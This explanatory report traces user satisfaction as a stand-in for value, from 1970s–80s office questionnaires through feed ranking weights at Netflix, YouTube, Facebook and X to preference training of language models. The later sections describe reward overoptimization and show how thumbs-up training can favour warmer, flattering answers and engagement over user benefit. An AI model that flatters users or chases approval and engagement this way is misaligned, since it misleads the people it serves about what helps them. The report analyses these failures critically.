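# User satisfaction as an optimization target, from information systems to preference-trained AI models

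## How user satisfaction came to stand for the value of a system

User satisfaction is a person's own favourable or unfavourable judgement of a computer system, or of one of its responses, expressed in a survey, a rating or a reaction button. For about fifty years people have used it as a surrogate measure, an easily measured substitute for the good a system does, which is usually hard to observe. Researchers began with questionnaires about office computing in the 1970s. Online services later ranked posts and videos by signs of what users liked, and developers of language models now train them partly on people's ratings. The office researchers mostly just reported satisfaction, but in these later uses it has become an optimization target, meaning that developers select or train systems to raise it.

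### A value that nobody could price

Firms were the first to face the problem of valuing a system, and their concern was money. *What Is the Value of Investment in Information Systems?* (Matlin, 1979) observed that managers often want to know what their spending on systems is worth, and divided the question into whether the firm got what it paid for and whether what it got was worth having. Expensive failures gave the question some urgency. *A Study of Critical Factors* (Retzer, 1977), a US Air Force thesis, collected several, including the Advanced Logistics System, an $800 million project that Congress cancelled in 1975.

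In principle, a system's net value is its benefits to the organization minus the cost of building and running it. *The Measurement of User Information Satisfaction* (Ives, Olson and Baroudi, 1983) gives three reasons why firms can seldom calculate this. Intangible costs, and especially intangible benefits, are hard to recognize and to express in money. When managers use a system for scattered, unstructured decisions, such as through one-off database queries, its value may be nearly impossible to assess objectively. Firms also sometimes fail to record data that would have shown how well a system performed. Missing data is an easier problem to fix than intangible benefits, because a firm can start keeping records. Online services later recorded nearly everything their users did, but still not how much users benefited.

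*Establishing the Value of Information Systems* says that managers tend to avoid objective evaluation because so many of the benefits are hard to quantify precisely. It argues that rough figures would still be enough to weed out systems that nobody could justify.

In 1974 Charles Gallagher surveyed 75 managers who used the same information system in a single company. He asked them to estimate the dollar value of a report and to rate it on pairs of opposed adjectives. Ives and colleagues reviewed the study and found the dollar figures of little use. Thirty percent of the managers gave no figure, saying they did not know what information systems cost. The other estimates varied enormously, and Gallagher never compared them with a report's actual value. The dollar estimates and adjective ratings also correlated too weakly to show that they measured the same thing. This weak correlation deserves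 more attention than it got. The field kept using adjective ratings, which were easier to use, although the one early attempt to compare them with a money value had not shown that they could replace it.

Ives and colleagues trace the theoretical case for asking about satisfaction to Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). On that account, a system that meets its users' needs reinforces their satisfaction with it, while users who do not get the information they need become dissatisfied and look elsewhere. Satisfaction can then be taken as evidence that the system meets users' needs. This inference works as long as users can tell whether the information they received was what they needed. A manager can tell when a report never arrives but may not notice when one is subtly wrong.

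Powers and Dickson (1973) applied the idea to twenty projects to build management information systems in ten firms. They asked managers how well the systems met their information needs, and came to regard user satisfaction as the most important criterion of success or failure. Ten years later, Ives and colleagues gave the concept its standard name and definition. User information satisfaction, or UIS, is the extent to which users believe that the information system available to them meets their information requirements. UIS therefore measures what users believe about the system rather than how well it actually meets their requirements.

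They also defended UIS as more than a stopgap. A technically good system that its users think poor, they argued, is a poor system. For office software this is plausible: a production manager who distrusts the stock report will not order by it, however accurate it is. But the claim runs in one direction only. It does not follow that a system its users think good is a good system, and anyone who sets out to raise satisfaction is relying on exactly that converse. (Nancy Melone's 1990 critique of the concept pressed on related ground.)

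### The questionnaire

By the early 1980s researchers had measured much the same thing under the names "felt need", "system acceptance" and "perceived usefulness", generally with a scale made for a single study. Ives and colleagues compared four instruments to find a standard. Gallagher's covered only reports. A 20-item form by Jenkins and Ricketts and a six-item form by Larcker and Lessig also left out services such as training and support, and Larcker and Lessig had tested theirs on 29 faculty members and graduate students doing a budgeting exercise. Ives and colleagues chose the fourth instrument, from Sammy Pearson's 1977 dissertation.

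In *Development of a Tool for Measuring and Analyzing Computer User Satisfaction*, Bailey and Pearson (1983) used the existing literature to list factors that affect satisfaction, then checked the list against interviews in which managers recalled particular good and bad incidents. The final list had 39 factors. Many concern the system's output, such as its accuracy, timeliness and completeness. Others concern how fairly the system's staff set priorities, the training they give, and even the involvement of top management.

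Respondents rate each factor on four pairs of opposed adjectives, plus satisfied–dissatisfied and important–unimportant. For "reliability of output information", the four pairs are consistent–inconsistent, high–low, superior–inferior and sufficient–insufficient. For each pair, the respondent ticks one of seven spaces, which run from "extremely" one adjective, through a neutral middle, to "extremely" the other. *User Information Satisfaction* (Ives, Olson and Baroudi, 1983) reprinted the forms and their instructions, which explain the scale with example ratings of an imaginary holiday in the Bahamas as extremely hectic, quite healthy, neither wonderful nor terrible, and slightly short.

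Two details of the form affect what the score can mean. The middle space stands for "neither", "equally both" and "does not apply", so a neutral tick from someone who has never seen the documentation looks the same as one from someone who finds it middling. The instructions also include "Rely on your first impressions." The designers wanted immediate reactions, which is reasonable when a busy manager has 39 factors to rate, but the same manager might reach a different judgement after a month of checking the reports against the warehouse.

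Pearson originally weighted each factor by the respondent's importance rating. Ives and colleagues dropped the weights because the weighted and unweighted totals correlated so highly that the weights added almost nothing. The full questionnaire took 20 to 30 minutes, so they shortened it by removing six factors whose statistics looked weak and keeping two adjective pairs for each of the rest. They also made a 13-factor short form for use when only an overall score was needed, choosing from the factors that clustered clearly with others in the statistical analysis.

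Security of data was among the six they removed. Pearson's managers had ranked it as moderately important, but it correlated only weakly with general satisfaction (0.22) and with the rest of the questionnaire (0.42), so Ives and colleagues considered its removal easy to justify. By the standards of psychometrics, the study of how to build sound tests, this was correct, because an item that does not vary with the others adds noise to the total. But because security was only weakly related to satisfaction, the standard questionnaire no longer measured something users said they cared about.

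*A Short Form Measure of User Information Satisfaction* (Baroudi and Orlikowski, 1987) scores each tick from −3 to +3, averages the two ticks for each of the 13 factors, and adds the averages to give a total between −39 and +39. Three subscores cover the information itself, the computing staff and their services, and the user's knowledge and involvement.

One of their cases, at a large paper company, shows the form at its most useful. Two departments used the same accounts system. Six people in accounts receivable rated it 24.7 on average, and ten in the credit department rated it 6.8. Follow-up interviews suggested a likely reason. Accounts receivable had a stable staff, many of whom had helped design the system and were friendly with the people who ran it, while the credit department had high turnover and only informal training. The 18-point gap was a good clue to a training problem, but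 either average alone would have been a misleading estimate of the system's worth.

Baroudi and Orlikowski acknowledged this limit and described UIS results as only a gauge, to follow up with interviews. Even so, their research center at New York University had received over sixty requests for the questionnaires in a year, mostly from practitioners. They also said that a manager who wanted only an overall figure might do better with a single question on a scale of 1 to 5.

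Retzer warned in 1977 that when a performance measure substitutes for an organization's real objective, people adopt the measure as their goal. He was writing about systems that organizations use to evaluate their own departments. He did not discuss satisfaction questionnaires, but nothing in his argument excludes them.

### Opinions checked against opinions

The questionnaire's makers tested whether it measured anything. Pearson tried it on 29 of the managers he had interviewed while building it. Ives and colleagues wanted respondents who had not helped build it, so they mailed it to 800 production managers in American manufacturing firms and got 280 back. In a separate mailing they sent a four-question form about how adequate, efficient and effective the data processing group was, and 200 managers completed both. Baroudi and Orlikowski tested the short form on 358 employees, mostly clerical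 and support staff, in 26 organizations around New York, and interviewed users in five of the organizations.

| Test | People | Result | What the score was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, full form | 29 | correlation of 0.79 | One overall satisfaction rating from an interview |
| Ives and colleagues, full form | 200 | correlation of 0.55 | The four-question form |
| Baroudi and Orlikowski, short form | 70 | averages of 14.5 and −5.1 | Whether users in interviews called themselves satisfied or dissatisfied |

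Everything in the right-hand column is another opinion, from the same users or their colleagues. The tests support the claim that the form captures how people feel about their systems, but they provide no evidence about whether satisfied managers ordered stock better than dissatisfied ones.

Even as a comparison of feelings, the figures show less agreement than they seem to. A correlation of 0.55 means the two forms share about 30 percent of their variance (0.55 squared), although the same managers filled in both and both were meant to measure satisfaction. Pearson's figure of 0.79 is higher, but it comes from a small group that had helped to shape the questions.

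Ives and colleagues also reported a reliability of 0.97, measured by Cronbach's alpha, which rises when answers to different parts of a questionnaire move together and when the questionnaire gets longer. For k scales with an average correlation of r between them, alpha is roughly kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With 39 scales, an average correlation of about 0.45 is enough to produce 0.97. Alpha doesn't measure accuracy, so managers who were all consistently mistaken about their systems could have produced the same figure. Ives and colleagues also suspected some inflation, because the favourable adjectives were all on the same side of the page and a tired respondent could tick straight down a column. Baroudi and Orlikowski reversed some of the pairs and still got 0.89 on the much shorter form, so column-ticking was probably not the main reason for the high figure.

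Ives and colleagues acknowledged that the instrument still had to be tested against objective measures of success. Other researchers later compared users' ratings with measured performance, but by then the instrument was already in wide use.

### The middle of the chain

At the first international conference on information systems in 1980, Peter Keen asked what the field's dependent variable was, meaning the outcome that its researchers were all trying to explain. To answer him, DeLone and McLean (1992), in *Information Systems Success*, reviewed 100 empirical studies from 1981 to 1987 and found nearly as many measures of success as studies. They sorted the measures into six categories, which they arranged as a chain.

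The chain starts with system quality, such as speed and dependability, and information quality, such as accuracy and relevance. Both affect use and user satisfaction, which also affect each other. Use and satisfaction in turn lead to individual impact, such as a better or quicker decision, which should eventually lead to organizational impact, such as lower costs. Satisfaction is therefore a consequence of quality and a step on the way to value. A study that measures only satisfaction leaves out both individual impact and the organizational impact that the firm wanted to know about.

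DeLone and McLean judged that satisfaction was probably the most widely used single measure of success, and they suggested three reasons. It is hard to call a system a failure when its users like it. Bailey and Pearson's questionnaire had given researchers a reliable tool for comparing studies. And most of the alternatives were either conceptually weak or difficult to obtain, though this is not evidence that satisfaction is a good measure. Researchers tended to avoid organizational performance because they could not separate a system's contribution from everything else that affects a firm's results. Only 28 of the 100 studies measured success in more than one category, so few could check whether satisfaction and impact were correlated.

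Use, the other measure in the middle of the chain, was known to be informative about value only when people could choose not to use the system. Employees who must use an accounting program have no such choice. Satisfaction became a more common measure partly because it still varied where use did not. But satisfaction is biased too. DeLone and McLean pointed to studies in which it correlated with people's attitudes toward computers in general, and advised researchers to measure those attitudes as well.

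The categories are also less separate than the diagram suggests. Li (1997) sorted Bailey and Pearson's 39 factors into them, placing response time and data security under system quality, and accuracy and timeliness under information quality. If a researcher uses this questionnaire to measure satisfaction and finds that satisfaction correlates with quality, the correlation arises partly because both measures include users' opinions of quality.

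DeLone and McLean revised the model in 2003 and looked back on the changes in *Information Systems Success Measurement* (2016). They added service quality at the start of the chain and intention to use alongside use. They merged the two kinds of impact into "net benefits", since effects can also reach work groups, industries and whole societies, and later renamed these "net impacts" to allow for harm. The most consequential change was a pair of feedback loops from net benefits to use and to satisfaction, so that good results raise satisfaction and bad results lower it. If those loops were strong, they would correct satisfaction over time and make it a fairly safe surrogate, but they can only work on results that users notice and trace back to the system.

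The usual tests of the model do not establish how strong its links to real benefits are. In *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models*, Rai, Lang and Welker (2002) fitted the 1992 version and a rival to data from 274 users of a university's student information system and found that both fit reasonably well. But the data came from a questionnaire, and the variable closest to a benefit was how useful the users thought the system was.

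### Whose interests, and by what yardstick

In the office studies, the person who filled in the form was rarely the one who paid for the system. *Successful Implementation of End-User Computing*, on ten large firms, describes user satisfaction and demonstrable profitability as two sides of success that sometimes conflict. Pleasing users often took heavy spending on tools and facilities. Top management then wanted the spending justified, and the stricter controls that followed could make users less satisfied. The conflict arose because users and management wanted different things. With a social media feed or a chatbot, the user is also the person the product is supposed to benefit, so any conflict is between what satisfies that person and what benefits them.

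Engagement is observed use, such as clicks, replies, watch time and likes. The concept comes from "use" in the DeLone and McLean model, and the same caution applies, because people may keep using a system for reasons other than its value to them. Economists draw a related distinction between stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked, and revealed preference, which is what their behaviour suggests they want. Satisfaction surveys fall under stated preference and engagement under revealed preference. Button presses are harder to classify. This report counts a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer as satisfaction because it is a judgement of that answer, while platforms usually count likes on a feed as engagement.

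Users' interests are what is good for the user, and no instrument reads that off directly either. Later studies use one of three yardsticks:

- **Measured outcome:** whether the user got the answer right, finished the task faster or learned the material.
- **Later or considered judgement:** what the user thinks after time has passed, after seeing the consequences, or after being asked to reflect.
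- **Well-being:** how the user's life is going, for instance in mood or loneliness.

Only measured outcomes don't depend on the user's opinion, but they are narrow, because a test score reflects only what the test covers. A considered judgement is still an opinion, though better informed than a first impression. Studies of well-being mostly rely on self-reports, and so many other things affect a person's mood that the effect of one piece of software is hard to isolate. The same difficulty led the office researchers to measure satisfaction.

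Measures of users' interests can also conflict. Suppose a student lets a program do the homework all term and then does badly on the exam. The program harmed the student's exam result, but it may have improved the student's well-being, since the student may have slept better and worried less during the term. Looking back, the student might regret the grade or might think the free evenings were worth it. Whether satisfaction matches users' interests therefore always depends on how those interests are measured, and two studies with opposite findings may have used different measures.

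## How ratings and clicks became training targets

In the 1980s, firms used questionnaires to evaluate finished systems. A firm might send one out once a year, and a manager would read the averages and perhaps arrange more training for the credit department. Someone could always ask why a score was low before changing the system.

A ranking algorithm predicts a score for every film or post it could show and puts the highest scorers on the screen, so the measure shapes what the user sees within a fraction of a second. Language-model developers adjust the model itself, in thousands of small steps, until its responses score higher. Flaws in the measure do much more damage in these systems than in a satisfaction survey. If managers rated their firm's software too generously in a survey, the firm got a flattering average, but the software stayed the same. A feed that ranks by clicks fills with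 misleading headlines when people click on them, and publishers then write more.

### From stars to watch time

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by mail, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that some 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. The contest scored entries by root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 stars. Thousands of teams competed over three years, and the winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 in 2009, an improvement of just under a tenth of a star.

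Netflix never put the full winning entry into service. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars* (2012) that the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. The business had also moved from mailing discs to streaming. Customers who waited days for a disc chose carefully and rated it afterwards. When streaming, they could try a film and drop it after ten minutes, and Netflix could record both actions.

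Netflix replaced star ratings with thumbs up and thumbs down in 2017. Todd Yellin, then a vice president of product, told reporters that thumbs had drawn 200 percent more ratings in tests. He also said that customers would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watch the silly films more often. A program that predicted star ratings perfectly could therefore still recommend films that people admire but don't start watching.

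YouTube based its recommendations on viewers' behaviour from the start, favouring videos that people clicked on until 2012, when it switched to watch time. Suppose one in five people who see a video's thumbnail click on it but leave after 30 seconds, while one in twenty click on a second video and stay for eight minutes. Each time YouTube shows them, the first video gets an average of 0.2 clicks and 6 seconds of viewing, and the second gets 0.05 clicks and 24 seconds. Switching from clicks to watch time would therefore move the second video above the first. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, recalled in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that the change immediately cut views by 20 percent.

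People can also watch for an hour and wish they hadn't, so YouTube later brought back star ratings through surveys. Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos rated four or five counts as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never see a survey or don't answer it, so YouTube trains a model to predict the ratings they would have given. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) cite such surveys in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* as evidence that platforms do not rank for engagement alone. Several of these researchers worked on Instagram's policies, so they had a stake in that conclusion, but the surveys do exist.

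Facebook changed its target in January 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for well-being, while passive reading and watching may not be. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021 show how engineers scored these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment thirty, with multipliers that depended on how the two people were connected. An angry comment could earn the same thirty points as a kind one, even though the research was about friendly contact.

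### The ranking formula

Most large feeds use some version of one general formula, whatever they choose to count:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take some action on seeing the post, such as liking it or replying. Each w is a weight, which is negative for unwelcome actions such as reporting the post. Machine-learning models estimate the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights and usually keep them secret.

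Twitter published its weights and much of its ranking code in spring 2023. No major platform had done so before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* The company revised the file within days, which probably explains why published figures conflict. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets. The revised list, reproduced in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, gives a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) uses these three weights in its simulated feed.

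The table applies the revised weights to two posts competing for one user's attention, a holiday photograph that many people like and a provocation that draws replies. The weights are Twitter's, but the probabilities are illustrative.

| Predicted action | Weight | Photograph: probability | Photograph: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 0.100 | 4% | 0.020 |
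| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 4% | 0.540 |
| Reply that the author engages with | 75 | 0.1% | 0.075 | 0.4% | 0.300 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.5% | −0.370 |
| Total | | | 0.212 | | 0.500 |

The provocation scores more than twice as high as the photograph, although the user is only a fifth as likely to like it and ten times as likely to object to it. Social Media Today describes negative feedback as asking to see less of the post or its author, or blocking or muting the author. These objections are the closest thing in the formula to a stated judgement, and they strongly affect the score. If their probability for the provocation rose from 0.5 to 0.9 percent, the photograph would score slightly higher.

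According to Twitter's file, the company originally set the weights so that each kind of action contributed about equally to an average post's score. People like posts far more often than they reply, so giving a reply 27 times the weight of a like doesn't mean Twitter valued it 27 times as much. If likes are 27 times as common as replies, the two contribute equally overall. A post gains when it draws unusually many replies for its number of likes, as the provocation does.

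According to the file, Twitter had since adjusted the weights to improve platform metrics, which it did not name. One was probably retention, meaning whether a user is still active after a set period. Drawing on industry experience, Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that executives care most about retention and would give up a significant amount of engagement for a small gain in it. In experiments, feeds ranked by predicted engagement retained substantially more users than chronological ones. Platforms then raised retention further by also predicting quality, since the most engaging posts are often clickbait, spam or scams. On this account, engagement is a surrogate for retention. The algorithm ranks posts by predicted engagement, and the company tunes the weights according to how many users return.

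### What X has published since

X (Twitter until July 2023) released an updated version of its code in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the code backwards from the user's timeline and found 30 ranking weights, all with a default value of 0.0. X sets the real values while the system runs and left them out of the release, so outsiders could see which kinds of engagement the system predicted but not how heavily it weighted each one. People kept circulating the 2023 figures as if they were current.

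In January 2026 X published a rewritten system, and Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported doubts that the code would help anyone understand how the feed behaves. The documentation for a further release in May (X, 2026) describes a single model, based on the company's language model Grok, that uses a user's history to predict fifteen actions, including blocking, muting and reporting. A weighted sum still combines the predictions, but the documentation gives the formula without the weights' values.

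In August 2026, X expanded the release to include the weight of each signal, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the repository with AI help, compares these weights with those from 2023. The weight of a like is unchanged, while a reply went from 13.5 to 5 and a report from −369 to −234. The post also lists a weight of 0.004 for each second the user is likely to spend looking at a post. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan had praised the 2023 formula for leaving such signals out, because people slow down to look at trashy posts they would never share.

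X had also made replies count for more between friends. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, did not comment directly to 404 Media for *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but responded in a post on X that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait. Bier described the fix as a 15-fold boost for friends' posts and said it had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost in the published code appears smaller. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow each other, raising it fourfold, from 5 to 20.

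Counting only likes and replies, the provocation in the example scored 0.56 points under the 2023 weights and the photograph scored 0.15. Under the August 2026 weights, the provocation's lead shrinks to 0.22 against 0.12, and readers' objections could reverse it. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases by a user named Mick, puts the August weight for "not interested" at −43.2. At that weight, a 0.5 percent chance of the response would take 0.216 points from the provocation, nearly all it had earned. Mick reports that the penalty has since grown to −55.72. Mick also reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and gives them no points for predicted replies, but could not confirm that the rule is live.

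### From pairwise choices to a trained model

A feed ranks existing posts, which collect reactions as they spread, but a chatbot composes a new response every time, so nobody has reacted to it yet. Developers therefore use preference training, which trains a language model to produce responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked out the main idea in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), using simulated robots and video games. They showed people pairs of clips a second or two long and asked which came closer to the intended behaviour. About 900 of these choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to score with a hand-written formula.

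Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, the company's general-purpose language model, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to sample requests. The resulting model then wrote four to nine answers to each new request, and contractors ranked them, which yielded six to 36 pairwise comparisons per request.

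The next step turns these comparisons into a number for any single answer. A reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a score, reads a request and an answer and returns a reward, r. Developers train it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

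If answers A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50 percent. If A's reward is 1 point higher, the probability is about 73 percent. It rises to about 88 percent with a 2-point lead and about 95 percent with a 3-point lead. During training, the reward model receives a penalty of −ln P for each comparison, where P is the probability it gave to the answer the person chose. If it scored A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

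The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would change no prediction, so the better of two bad answers can get a high reward, with no indication that both were bad. The formula also doesn't separate how strongly people prefer an answer from how many people prefer it. If 73 percent of people prefer A, the gap is 1, whether they prefer it mildly and the others can't stand it, or they love it and the others hardly mind.

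The last step trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this leads to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stood for stops improving or gets worse. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximizes the average of

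r − β × ln(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the same answer, and β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model. If training reached the exact optimum, p_new would be proportional to p_start times e^(r/β) for every answer.

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give two answers whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 1, the trained model gives the preferred answer 73 percent of the time, which is exactly the share of people the formula expects to prefer it. At β = 0.1, the odds become e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always gives that answer even though more than a quarter of people would prefer the other. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, but they move in this direction, and they give raters more influence than office questionnaires gave the people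 who filled them in.

The method worked well enough to become standard. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues later showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can skip the separate reward model. Because the optimum above links rewards to probabilities, developers can put the language model's own probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

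Developers now train models on other signals as well as people's opinions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its R1 model (January 2025) largely on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. A later stage of training used reward models of human preference for everyday requests. For its V3.2 model (December 2025), the company instead had a language model grade answers to such requests against a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each request. Through 2025 and 2026, developers also extended checkable rewards to longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase.

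These additions make approval a smaller part of training than it was in 2022. But a program cannot check whether a condolence letter has the right tone or whether advice about a marriage is wise, so developers still depend on human judgement, or a model's imitation of it, for such requests.

### Annotators and users

The ratings in Ouyang and colleagues' study were paid contractors' estimates of how good an answer was for someone else, so strictly speaking they did not measure user satisfaction. About 40 screened contractors compared answers side by side, following written guidelines on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. When these aims conflicted, the guidelines put helpfulness first for the training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluations. The contractors had time to look things up, but still agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

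A user who presses thumbs-up knows why they asked the question and sometimes knows whether the answer worked. But the user has no rating guidelines, usually sees only one answer, and may press the button before trying the advice. Most users never press it. Companies still have good reason to want this feedback, because it costs them almost nothing, covers the requests people really make, and comes from the people the product is meant to serve. Meta has trained a model on users' Love reactions, and OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its April 2025 update of GPT-4o.

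Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, so thumbs data lacks the pairs that the Bradley-Terry formula needs. Developers can train a model to predict the probability p that a rating will be a thumbs-up, much as a feed predicts likes, and use the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), as the reward. A 73 percent chance of approval again gives a reward of about 1. Developers can also create artificial pairs by generating several answers to a request and treating the ones with the highest and lowest predicted approval as winner and loser. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) needs no pairs. It makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, relative to the starting model, and lets developers weight the two groups separately when one is much larger.

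None of these methods recovers what the silent users thought. Suppose 10,000 people read a plain answer and 9,000 are satisfied. If 1 percent of the satisfied readers press thumbs-up and 5 percent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the company receives 90 ups and 50 downs, or 64 percent approval. Now suppose a warmer, more flattering answer satisfies only 8,000 people, but 3 percent of them press thumbs-up, while the thumbs-down rate stays at 5 percent. That answer gets 240 ups and 100 downs, or 71 percent approval. Training a model on these presses would favor the answer that satisfied fewer people. The problem arises whenever some answers make people more likely to respond. Comparisons by paid annotators avoid it, because the annotators must judge every pair they receive.

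Developers can also train on how people use a system instead of on their judgements. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early example from Chai Research, which runs social chatbots for casual conversation. They derived labels automatically from how users interacted with the chatbots and trained a reward model on those labels. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it generate several candidate replies at each turn and used the reward model to reject the low-scoring ones.

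The company tested this on groups of 10,000 new daily users. With GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, average conversation length rose by up to 70 percent and retention by more than 30 percent. These effects are large for a method that only filters replies, and they are good evidence that a reward model can learn what keeps people talking. Feed companies were already raising the same kinds of measures, but neither conversation length nor retention shows whether users liked the conversations or benefited from them.

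## Arguments for and against satisfaction as a target

The case for training a system on users' ratings, even imperfect ones, is that users know things about their own situation that nobody else does, and that every alternative has somebody else decide what is good for them.

### The case for asking users

One argument for satisfaction as a target is that a user's rating, though it may be hasty, comes from the person who has the problem. An annotator comparing two recipes for lentil soup can't tell that the person who asked owns one pan and hates cumin. A doctor reviewing a chatbot's medical advice may know the drug well but know nothing about the patient's night shifts. Even OpenAI's screened contractors often disagreed with one another, so careful outsiders are partly guessing.

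There is also a commercial argument for satisfaction, because an online user is a customer who can easily switch to a competitor. *The State of Research on Information System Satisfaction* (Khalifa and Liu, 2004) cites marketing research that strongly links satisfaction to retention, and keeping a customer is much cheaper than finding a new one. A company that ignores dissatisfied users therefore loses them, whereas the people who ran the accounts system faced little risk of losing theirs.

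A different argument for satisfaction is that overriding users' choices is paternalistic. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical woman named Alice who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it follows her earlier instruction but overrules her current one. A defender of satisfaction can say that Alice is an adult and gets to decide, even if the food is bad for her.

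That is a claim about authority, whereas the soup and night-shift examples were about knowledge. Evidence that users misjudge answers weakens the argument from knowledge but not the argument from authority. But Alice has authority only over her own dinner. If a company trains its assistant on her thumbs-up, it changes what the assistant tells other people, who didn't rate the answer. The objection to paternalism is a good reason to follow users' instructions and let them choose their own settings, but a much weaker reason to train a shared system on their approval.

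Gelderman (1998), in *The relation between user satisfaction, usage of information systems and performance*, lists three assumptions behind the argument from knowledge in an office: managers know their own information needs, their goals match the firm's, and their performance improves once the system meets those needs. The second assumption is mostly unnecessary for a personal chatbot, because the user's own goals are the ones that count. The other two are still needed, and they are less likely to hold when users ask about things they don't understand, which is a common reason for asking.

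### Satisfaction as an attitude

Researchers relied on user satisfaction for nearly two decades without a thorough review of its theory, until Melone (1990) published *A Theoretical Assessment of the User-Satisfaction Construct in Information Systems Research*. She questioned the use of satisfaction as a stand-in for effectiveness and argued that it closely resembles what psychologists call an attitude, a lasting positive or negative feeling about a person, object or issue.

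If satisfaction is an attitude, it may serve purposes other than evaluating the software. A manager who championed the new stock system might rate it highly to protect their reputation, while a clerk who resents the computing department might rate it poorly as a polite way to complain. On Bailey and Pearson's form, both ratings would look like judgements of the system.

Melone also considered how behaviour influences attitude. Someone who has used a clumsy program for three years may have grown to like it through use, although the usual assumption is that liking a system leads people to use it. High satisfaction would then partly reflect habit. This matters more for a feed or a chatbot than for a stock report, since the designers of a feed can do a great deal to form the habit.

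The link from attitude to effectiveness was the weakest part of the theory. Goodhue (1986), in *IS Attitudes*, had already complained that the field had no convincing explanation of it, and that statistically significant results could not substitute for one. Goodhue turned to research on job satisfaction, where psychologists had spent decades trying to show that people who like their jobs do them better. Victor Vroom's 1964 review of 20 such studies found a median correlation of 0.14 between job satisfaction and performance.

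Goodhue's solution was to ask users what they believe about how well the system fits their task, and to keep those beliefs separate from their feelings. Someone can check a user's answer to "Does the report include last week's deliveries?" but not to "Are you satisfied with the report?" *A Theoretical Integration of User Satisfaction and Technology Acceptance* later also distinguished what people think of a system from what they think of using it. For example, a person can think a tax program is very good and still dread using it.

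Gelderman defended satisfaction against Melone's criticism. By his account, she argued that users may have no attitude until they answer a questionnaire, and that an attitude nobody has articulated won't influence what they do. He replied that satisfaction doesn't need to influence anything. If meeting managers' information needs makes them both more satisfied and more effective, then satisfaction indicates effectiveness even if it doesn't cause it.

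This is a good defence of satisfaction as a measure, but it weakens the case for satisfaction as a target. If satisfaction and performance are correlated only because both depend on good information, then a developer who raises satisfaction in another way, such as by using a warmer tone, has no reason to expect better performance.

### Picking the best-rated of ten

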